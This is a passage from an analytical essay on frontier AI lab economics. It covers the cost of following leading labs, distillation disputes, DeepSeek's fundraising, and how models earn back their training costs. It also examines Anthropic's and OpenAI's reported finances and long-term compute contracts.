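*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the price of running models rather than training them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. The confidence interval for the algorithmic part is 1.5 to 6.75, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning for each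 answer. Amodei's pattern therefore also appears in the prices customers pay.

The highest estimate is for catching up, and comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It considers only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 a year by one averaging method and about 60 by another. The author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. These figures could be too high if later models had more training aimed at the benchmarks. They also measure the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached, so they are the right measure for a follower but much less useful to a leader.

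Suppose that a leader spends $1 billion on a model this year and triples its budget every year, while the cost of any given capability falls 3 to 6 times a year. A follower wants to match the model that the leader had a year earlier:

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's cost if costs fall 3x a year | Follower's cost if costs fall 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | – | – |
| 2 | $3 billion | $333 million | $167 million |
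| 3 | $9 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 4 | $27 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

The follower spends between a ninth and an eighteenth of what the leader spends that year. The leader also benefits from the better methods, so its $3 billion in year 2 buys what $9 billion to $18 billion would have bought with year 1's methods. But the follower's costs also triple every year. Following therefore delays any given level of spending by two to three years, and a follower that wants to keep its place will eventually need billions too.

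The cost also depends heavily on how closely the follower wants to follow. If the leader's budget grows g times a year, costs fall e times a year, and the follower is t years behind, the follower pays this share of the leader's current budget:

share = 1 / (g × e)^t

With g = 3 and e between 3 and 6, staying one year behind costs 6% to 11% of the leader's budget, and staying four months behind costs 38% to 48%. MIRI's range for e lowers the four-month figure to 18% to 28%. The formula is crude. It understates the follower's cost by assuming that every improvement in methods reaches the follower immediately and for free, and overstates it by assuming that the follower has to match the leader's failed experiments. Still, it suggests that a lab can follow cheaply at a lag of a year but not at four months.

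A follower also has to be large enough to use the improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that methods became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In that estimate, changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes independent of scale contributed only about 2.6, which is much lower than other measures, according to the review. If the estimate is even roughly right, a university group with a few dozen chips gets little from the progress that helped DeepSeek, which had thousands.

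### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation makes it even cheaper to follow the frontier. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the developer the cost of the experiments and human-written examples that taught the strong model to answer well. Labs often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on R1's outputs.

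A lab can also distil a rival's model without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. DeepSeek's researchers have denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the public internet now contains a lot of AI-written answers, and any model trained on its text will pick up some of them.

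Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of progress because the compute for a distilled model's own training run doesn't include the compute someone else used to train its teacher. Any claim that a follower reached the frontier for a few million dollars can leave out spending in the same way. If the follower distilled a rival's model, the rival's investors paid for part of the result. Distillation also helps much less with surpassing the teacher, so followers would still need some lab to advance the frontier.

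### What the followers did next

Liang once said that "money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was the American ban on advanced chips. In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. It raised more than $7.4 billion, about $3 billion of it from Liang himself, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. In October it raised about $15 billion more, after increasing its target at least twice. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that the company has begun spending more aggressively on data centers and is preparing to list its shares. The two rounds total about 16% of what Anthropic has raised since its founding.

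DeepSeek got this money on unusually good terms. Most of the investors had to put it into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Only a Chinese state fund, which put in about $150 million, kept voting rights. Before they invested, Liang told investors that he would put research toward artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term profit. Mint reports that some of them have still pushed for more ways to charge users, and that DeepSeek is enlarging its teams for software agents, which could bring in revenue. So the pressure described in premise 4 of the capital argument appeared quickly, even from investors who can't vote or sell. It isn't yet clear how much that pressure has changed what DeepSeek does.

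The fundraising doesn't prove that DeepSeek's training bill had outgrown Liang's fortune, because DeepSeek also needs chips to serve its users. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model* reports a five-hour outage in October that some experts blamed on too little computing capacity. American export rules also limit which chips DeepSeek can buy. An analyst in Beijing cited in Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* said that without access to the best American chips, DeepSeek had no reason to match its US rivals' budgets. Its low spending was therefore partly involuntary, and it might have spent much more without those limits.

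DeepSeek has kept finding efficiencies and has used them to build more ambitious models, just as Amodei predicted of American labs. It released the finished version of V4-Pro on 13 August 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). On 10 September it introduced V4.1-Flash, which uses only 8 billion active parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one, and which did better than V4-Pro on DeepSeek's benchmarks. DeepSeek said it would phase out V4-Pro, about a month after releasing it. It attributed the improvement to new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning. It described the new architecture as designed for scaling to larger models, and a V4.1-Pro is on the way.

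In DeepSeek's own tests, an October update of V4.1-Flash scored 77 on a software development benchmark, against 74 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models in September, so even on tests that DeepSeek chose, it had caught up only with their previous generation. Broader comparisons show a larger gap. In September, Xiaomi reported a score of 46 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability, ahead of 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

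None of these followers has a small budget. Xiaomi has a large electronics business to pay for its models, MiniMax and Z.ai have already sold shares to the public, and Moonshot is preparing to. DeepSeek was the best example of a lab that could stay close to the frontier without investors, but that arrangement lasted only about a year and a half after V3.

### Which version of the argument survives

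A lab that wants to lead still needs capital even if training becomes cheap. Better methods make each dollar go further, but the leader's rivals have the same methods, and the leader has to pay for the experiments that show which ideas work. If rivals can follow cheaply, the leader may be under even more pressure to keep spending. When they are four months behind, for example, a leader that stops for four months can expect to lose its advantage.

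The argument that a lab needs commercial capital is weaker for labs content to follow the frontier, but it still holds for those that want to follow closely. DeepSeek's record suggests that staying within a few months of the frontier now takes tens of billions of dollars, more than a philanthropist is likely to give. A lab willing to be a year or two behind needs much less, and a patron or a government could plausibly pay. A group of Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, in about 6 million chip-hours, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek's V3 took. Apertus is well short of the frontier, but it was publicly funded and its developers have no investors to satisfy.

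The argument that labs need a lot of capital is weakest for safety research. A researcher can download a nearly state-of-the-art model, inspect its parameters, retrain it and try to make it misbehave, paying only for the computing. Open models were much further from the frontier in 2023, when Anthropic argued that such work required a lab that builds its own large models.

Anthropic could reply that the most serious dangers may appear first in the newest models, which only people inside the leading labs can study for those four months. It could add that outside researchers have little say over how a leading lab trains and releases its models. Both replies are reasonable, but seeing dangers early and having influence are much narrower grounds for raising $141.1 billion than the claim that safety research needs frontier models.

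## How a model must earn back its cost before it goes out of date

Competitors can match a leading lab's new model within months, so the lab has to earn back the model's cost fairly quickly. How well it manages this largely determines how much money it needs from investors. In the summer of 2025, Amodei explained in two interviews why a lab could lose billions of dollars a year and still have a sound business.

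### Profitable models, unprofitable companies

On Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, Amodei described a hypothetical lab that trains a model for $100 million in 2023. The model brings in $200 million in 2024, but the lab spends $1 billion that year on the next one. The second model brings in $2 billion in 2025, but the lab spends $10 billion that year on a third.

| Year | Cost of training the new model | Revenue from last year's model | Company's cash flow |
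|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | – | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $200 million | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | –$8 billion |

In the example, each model on sale has earned twice what it cost, but the company loses more every year because it is always paying for a model ten times as expensive as the one it is selling. Amodei called the example cartoonish. In the other interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said the numbers were not close to Anthropic's.

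The example has a simple general form:

cash flow = (m × C) − (g × C) = (m − g) × C

Here C is the cost of the model the lab is now selling, m is that model's revenue divided by its cost, and g is how many times more the next model costs. The lab loses cash when g is greater than m. In Amodei's example m is 2 and g is 10, so each year the lab loses eight times the cost of the model it is selling. It would lose only C if costs tripled, and it would break even if they doubled.

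A more realistic m also subtracts the cost of inference. In February 2026, Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a second hypothetical example, in which a $1 billion model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run for customers. That leaves $3 billion, so m is 3. The company spends $10 billion on the next model, so it loses $7 billion.

The result depends heavily on what the lab counts as the cost of a model. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024, so counting them alone makes m about ten times higher. It is fairer to count the experiments too, because a lab can't produce the final run without them.

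Amodei's account also leaves open whether the newest model, which is always the most expensive, will pay for itself. In his example, the two models that have paid for themselves cost $1.1 billion together, and the third, which has not yet done so, cost $10 billion. A lab could truthfully say that every earlier model had been profitable, but those models would account for only a tenth of its spending. If the third model earned nothing, the lab would have lost $8.9 billion over the three years. Amodei accepts this risk. He told Collison that if models stopped improving, labs would take a one-time loss and the business would return to its earlier size.

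On reported figures, Amodei's claim that each model pays for itself was not true of Anthropic in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) puts the company's gross margin that year, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at minus 94%. Anthropic therefore spent $1.94 to serve customers for every dollar they paid, which left nothing to pay back the cost of training. It expected the margin to reach 50% in 2025. When Amodei gave the interviews, his claim had at best only recently become true of his own company.

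### How long a model keeps its price

Amodei said in a July 2025 interview that he expected the price of any given level of intelligence to fall, while the price of the best available model would stay about the same. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of a 5- to 10-fold fall each year supports the first prediction. A lab that keeps selling the same model has to keep cutting its price or lose customers to cheaper rivals.

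Suppose that a model's usage stays constant and its price falls smoothly by a factor of f each year. Its total revenue, however long the lab keeps selling it, is then

total revenue = R / ln f

where R is what it would earn in a year at its opening price. A model that opens at $100 million a month would earn about $750 million in total if prices fell fivefold a year, and about $520 million if they fell tenfold. That is equivalent to between five and seven and a half months at the opening price.

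Constant usage is a pessimistic assumption, because customers use more when prices fall. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thinks Anthropic can make up for falling prices if usage grows faster than the price per token declines. So far, usage has grown faster. By September 2026, customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But Anthropic released several models during that year, so the increase doesn't show how long any one of them would have kept earning money.

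Collison suggested that models pay for themselves in nine to twelve months, and Amodei declined to give specific numbers. If the true figure is anywhere near that, a lab can't recover a model's cost before competitors catch up, so customers have to keep paying afterward. Epoch AI estimates the lead over the best open-weight models at only about four months, and the lead over other closed labs is presumably shorter. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers will keep paying because the cost of switching suppliers outlasts a lead on benchmarks, which it expects to halve in six to twelve months. That argument rests on an analyst's judgment rather than a measurement.

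The third quarter of 2026 was a partial test of this. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to users disliking several versions of Claude Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve, and a shortage of chips would also have slowed its growth. Revenue still rose by almost half while many users preferred a rival's model, so customers apparently leave more slowly than benchmark rankings change.

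Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that staying competitive takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Patel told Amodei that a lab that stopped training would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei agreed that a lab that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. But he expects that every lab will eventually have to spend roughly the same on each new model as on the last, because the industry's computing power is growing about threefold a year, whereas he expects AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10% to 20% a year. In the formula, g would then fall to about 1, and any m above 1 would bring a profit. He expects m to stay above 1 because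 the business is so expensive to enter that only three or four companies will remain, as in cloud computing, and because their models differ more than cloud services do.

Dubach is less confident. In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, he argues that labs are locked into releasing ever more expensive models because open models would otherwise catch up and offer the same abilities for much less. If he is right, cutting g would also cut m, because a lab can charge high prices when it is ahead, and it is ahead because it keeps spending more. Amodei's reply depends on customers caring about differences between models that are about equally capable. Nobody can test that properly until scaling slows, but evidence from the third quarter of 2026 mildly supports him.

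### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus lets us compare these ideas with a real lab's results. American rules require the full-year accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but not the part-year figures. The third-quarter numbers below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and the rest come from its *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

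| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $42.0 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $693 million | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $567 million | $23.3 billion |

Most of the net losses come from an accounting charge for Anthropic's rising value. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts the charge for 2025 at $34.3 billion, up from $5.4 billion the year before and $1 billion in 2023.

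The table also shows that Anthropic booked $41 million of revenue in its first year of sales and $386 million in its second. Amodei often cites higher figures. He told Collison that he had predicted $100 million and $1 billion for those years and that the company had achieved both, so he must have meant the run rate at the end of each year. Revenue grew about tenfold a year on either measure.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was about 1.9 times its 2024 computing bill, close to the factor of two in Amodei's example, though this bill includes inference as well as training. With costs growing threefold rather than tenfold, the formula gives a shortfall of $2.7 billion. The operating loss was three times that because Anthropic spent another $5.3 billion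 on everything other than computing, including $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries.

In 2026 revenue overtook the computing bill:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | –$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
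| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | –$0.6 billion |

The ratios for the second and third quarters are from Sacra, an investment research site, and the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. Sacra also reports that in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

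Anthropic did not plan this. In November 2025 it projected $15.2 billion in revenue for all of 2026, which it passed in six months, and it had told investors to expect its first profits in 2028. Amodei told Patel that a lab has to order its computing long before it knows how much customers will want, so it makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates.

Amodei illustrated this with a lab that buys $100 billion of computing a year and plans to use half for training and half for inference. If the inference half brings in $150 billion of revenue, the lab makes $50 billion. If fewer customers come, the spare chips go to research, and the lab gets a better model but loses money. If more come, inference takes chips from research and profits rise. He doesn't think the lab should put everything into research, because the returns diminish. Raising the research share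 from 50% to 70% would cost $20 billion and allow a training run only 1.4 times larger, which under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law would reduce the model's loss by less than 2%.

Anthropic's second quarter fits his explanation well, since demand far exceeded the forecast and the company made its first operating profit. It usually books computing 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at much higher prices to end the shortage, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects another quarter or two of profit and then a return to losses.

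### OpenAI's reported figures

OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures come from leaks and press reports. The best source is its audited statement for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier.

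These accounts are hard to reconcile with what Sam Altman told reporters in August 2025: "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Without the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI projected for research and development computing, it would still have had an operating loss of nearly $12 billion. Altman's claim could be true only if he was also excluding other large costs, such as researchers' pay.

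The only figures for 2026 are reports from people who have seen OpenAI's finances, which *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) summarizes. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, which implies a forecast of about $25 billion. It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, while revenue triples from $35 billion to $105 billion. In the third quarter it reportedly had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic has lost on its operations since it was founded. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters (2026) asked about the cash forecasts.

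OpenAI therefore lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue in that quarter, and Anthropic lost about 3 cents. Part of the difference is that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom pay nothing but add to the inference bill. Greg Brockman said OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is more than its expected revenue for the year. Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months was 57% of its revenue.

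A widely repeated figure that makes OpenAI look much healthier is hard to reconcile with its quarterly revenue and annual forecast. At the end of September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI earned that much in September and $10 billion in the whole quarter, it earned only $4.2 billion in July and August together, so its monthly revenue would have had to nearly triple in September. Three more months at that pace would bring in $17.5 billion. Together with the third quarter's $10 billion, that would leave only $7.5 billion of the annual forecast for the first half of the year. OpenAI had expected to end 2025 at a run rate of $20 billion, which would bring in $10 billion in six months without any growth.

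So the $70 billion can't be a run rate based on booked revenue. It may include contracts that customers have signed but not started paying for, or it may be wrong. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) put the run rate near $50 billion in October. That is plausible, since it requires revenue of about $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion a month in July and August.

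Neither lab publishes the cost of each model, but the formula also works for a whole company if C is the previous year's total costs. Then m is this year's revenue divided by those costs, and g is the growth in total costs. For OpenAI, expected revenue plus expected cash burn gives total spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027.

| Lab and period | m | g | m − g |
|---|---|---|---|
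| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.4 | 3.8 | –2.4 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | 2.6 | 2.7 | –0.1 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (reported forecast) | 1.0 | 2.4 | –1.3 |
| OpenAI, 2027 (reported forecast) | 1.3 | 1.8 | –0.5 |

The OpenAI rows are less reliable, because cash spending leaves out staff pay in shares and includes purchases whose cost accountants spread over several years. The Anthropic row for 2026 compares nine months with a full year, so both of its ratios will be higher by December. Even so, the two labs are in different positions. Relative to the year before, Anthropic's costs grew almost as much in nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, but it came close to breaking even because revenue grew faster. OpenAI's forecast depends on tripling its revenue. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and spending went ahead as planned, it would burn $75 billion in 2027 instead of $40 billion.

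### Exchanging investors for customers

Anthropic's results show that a frontier lab's revenue can catch up with its costs while those costs are still growing severalfold a year. This weakens the part of the capital argument about investors, at least for a lab whose sales grow as fast as Anthropic's have. Investors' money still helps, partly by earning interest. According to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of 2026, which is more than its operating loss for the period.

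But a lab that funds itself from revenue depends on its customers, who can leave more easily than investors. A shareholder who regrets buying can only sell the shares to somebody else, and the lab keeps the money. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, according to The Indian Express. Some large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, but many could cut back at any time.

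Anthropic has become less dependent on its five largest customers, which supplied 36% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third. Their spending still roughly doubled, from about $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, so losing one would now cost Anthropic more money but a smaller share of its revenue.

Dependence on customers can also make it expensive for a lab to enforce its own rules. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss of about $1.3 billion in the same period. The company keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. It expects the share to fall as enforcement improves, but says it doesn't know how much this will reduce its revenue.

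If a sudden loss of customers had cut Anthropic's usage-based revenue by a fifth in the third quarter while its costs stayed the same, its operating loss would have been about $3.3 billion. Its cash could cover losses of that size for years, but its costs will rise because about $70 billion of its computing commitments falls due within twelve months.

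## Long-term compute contracts and what they commit a lab to

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity for years ahead, and the lab often has to pay whether or not it uses that capacity. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months. Anthropic has booked about $38 billion in revenue since it began selling Claude. If such contracts force a lab to keep growing, premise 5 of the capital argument holds no matter how patient the lab's investors are.

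### How a lab reserves computing

Before a lab can rent a large block of computing, somebody has to make the chips, build a data center and connect it to enough power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes from the prospectus that most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan and that Anthropic competes for computing with much richer technology companies. Permits and lawsuits can hold up the power supply. Because of these delays, Anthropic books most of its capacity at least a year ahead. Its suppliers often borrow to build, and lenders want a customer who has promised to pay.

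The strictest common term in a long-term compute contract is a minimum spend. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and must pay the difference if it spends less, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. If it used only $90 billion of Amazon's services, it would owe another $20 billion without receiving any services for it. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract.

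Other contracts are looser. Under some, the lab pays only for capacity the supplier has delivered, so it owes nothing for a data center that is never finished. Some lapse if the supplier fails to get financing, a building or permits, and a few let either side leave at short notice. A lab with too much capacity may also be able to pass some of it on, though cloud customers usually need their supplier's permission.

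Anthropic has begun to arrange some of its computing capacity under a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which other companies provide the building, power and daily operations, and Anthropic leases the chips. It secures the space early and waits to commit to chips until it knows better what it needs, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). This is sensible because buildings and power take the longest to arrange and chips lose value fastest.

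### What Anthropic has signed

The contracts below are the ones that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports from the October prospectus. Broadcom designs chips with Google, SpaceXAI is the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that trains the Grok models, and Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out AI chips.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
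|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, some already running | Only on a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
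| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | If Nscale misses its targets or breaks the contract |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion can end if Lambda does not secure its building in time |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | First chips in 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

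A week later, Anthropic raised the Google figure to about $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

The contracts' totals are a poor guide to their annual cost. Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year and Google's about $16.5 billion. SpaceXAI's contract comes to about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. It is also the easiest to leave. Anthropic can give notice on one part in January 2027 and on the other in March, so it could be out of both by the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop this contract first, because Anthropic wants to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

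SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, can also end the contract on 90 days' notice, so it could take away a large part of Anthropic's computing in three months. But SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by doing so. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, supplied $5.0 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than a third of the total.

In its prospectus, as amended on 2 November, Anthropic reported total commitments of $895.4 billion and classed $213.8 billion of that as conditional or open to termination. The remaining $680 billion or so, about three-quarters of the total, is hard to get out of. Avoiding the conditional part would also save little in the near term, because only $4.3 billion of it is payable before October 2027.

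### Why the published totals differ

Around the time of the filing, reports of Anthropic's commitments ranged from about $475 billion, in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, to more than $800 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* used a confidential September draft. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) describes the two parts of the range in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

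| Total | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda |
| $518 billion | Reuters | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom and AMD, at their September amounts |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity due in 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All eight suppliers in the table of contracts, plus the same later capacity |
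| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | All signed purchase commitments and leases, through 2045 |

Most of the variation between totals comes from whether they include leased chips, smaller suppliers and capacity that Anthropic expects to buy later. The totals also mix minimums with maximums. Kahn's "at least" $475 billion includes the most that Anthropic could pay SpaceXAI, which it may never spend. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) makes the same criticism of MarketWatch's $807 billion estimate and warns against reading it as fixed liabilities.

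Anthropic's own total is the best guide to what it has promised, but it leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount. A table of contractual obligations in the prospectus totals only $320.0 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The table's total appears to be lower mostly because it omits leases that have not started and contracts signed after September. None of these totals is a debt in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic will get computing in return for the money.

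### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. At the end of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, according to Kahn. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, were then about $265.6 billion, or about 25 times as much. Because many customers can leave at short notice, Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign non-cancelable multi-year contracts, which would narrow the gap.

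In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A rough calculation gives an idea of how rapidly. Computing and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. To pay $70 billion for computing in twelve months and keep the same ratio, Anthropic would need

$70 billion / 0.55 ≈ $127 billion of revenue

Anthropic's run rate in October 2026 was about $81 billion, so revenue over the year would have to average 57% more than that. This is only an illustration, because the figures aren't defined in quite the same way. The $70 billion is cash due under contracts and includes a little that isn't for computing, while the 55% is based on expenses in the accounts, some of them for short-term capacity. Anthropic calculates run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its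 monthly subscription fees.

Anthropic needs the $127 billion in revenue to keep its margins, but it needs much less to cover its costs. Its non-compute costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding a non-cash charge for matching donations. If they stay at that level, it would need about $93 billion in revenue to cover all its costs in the coming year. October's run rate would leave it about $12 billion short, which its cash could easily cover.

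The later years matter more. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Suppose that its revenue never rises above October's run rate and its other costs also stay where they are:

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing and other commitments | $452 billion |
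| Other costs | $97 billion |
| Revenue | $344 billion |
| Shortfall | $205 billion |
| Cash in June plus proceeds of the listing | $211 billion |

Anthropic could therefore barely meet its commitments for four years without any revenue growth. It would then have almost no money left and another $449 billion to pay by 2045. The calculation understates the difficulty in one way, because with prices falling, Anthropic would have to sell much more usage each year just to keep its revenue flat. Even so, the contracts seem to commit Anthropic more to maintaining its revenue than to growing as it has so far.

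In his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei imagined a company that expects its revenue to keep growing tenfold a year and buys $1 trillion of computing for the end of 2027. If revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Such a company could be right about the technology and still fail if customers came a year late, because the delay would leave it with a tenth of the revenue it expected.

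At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic avoids this by planning around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes. But a lab with too little capacity loses customers to its competitors. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. Revenue was growing at a similar speed, which makes the increase look less reckless. The commitments were about five and a half times the run rate in December and just under six times the second quarter's annualized revenue in June. The present total is about eleven times October's run rate, but it includes leases, which the earlier figures left out.

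### OpenAI's plans and its orders

OpenAI's commitments are harder to add up, because it has published no prospectus and has mixed binding contracts with looser plans in its announcements. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, and it later raised that to $856 billion. The main deals behind these numbers differ a lot in how firmly they bind OpenAI:

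| Supplier | Size of the deal | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion over five years | Contract |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | Contract |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, then another $100 billion over eight | Contracts |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Contracts |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips, in stages | Agreement |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips | Term sheet |
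| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts, with up to $100 billion of investment by Nvidia | Letter of intent |

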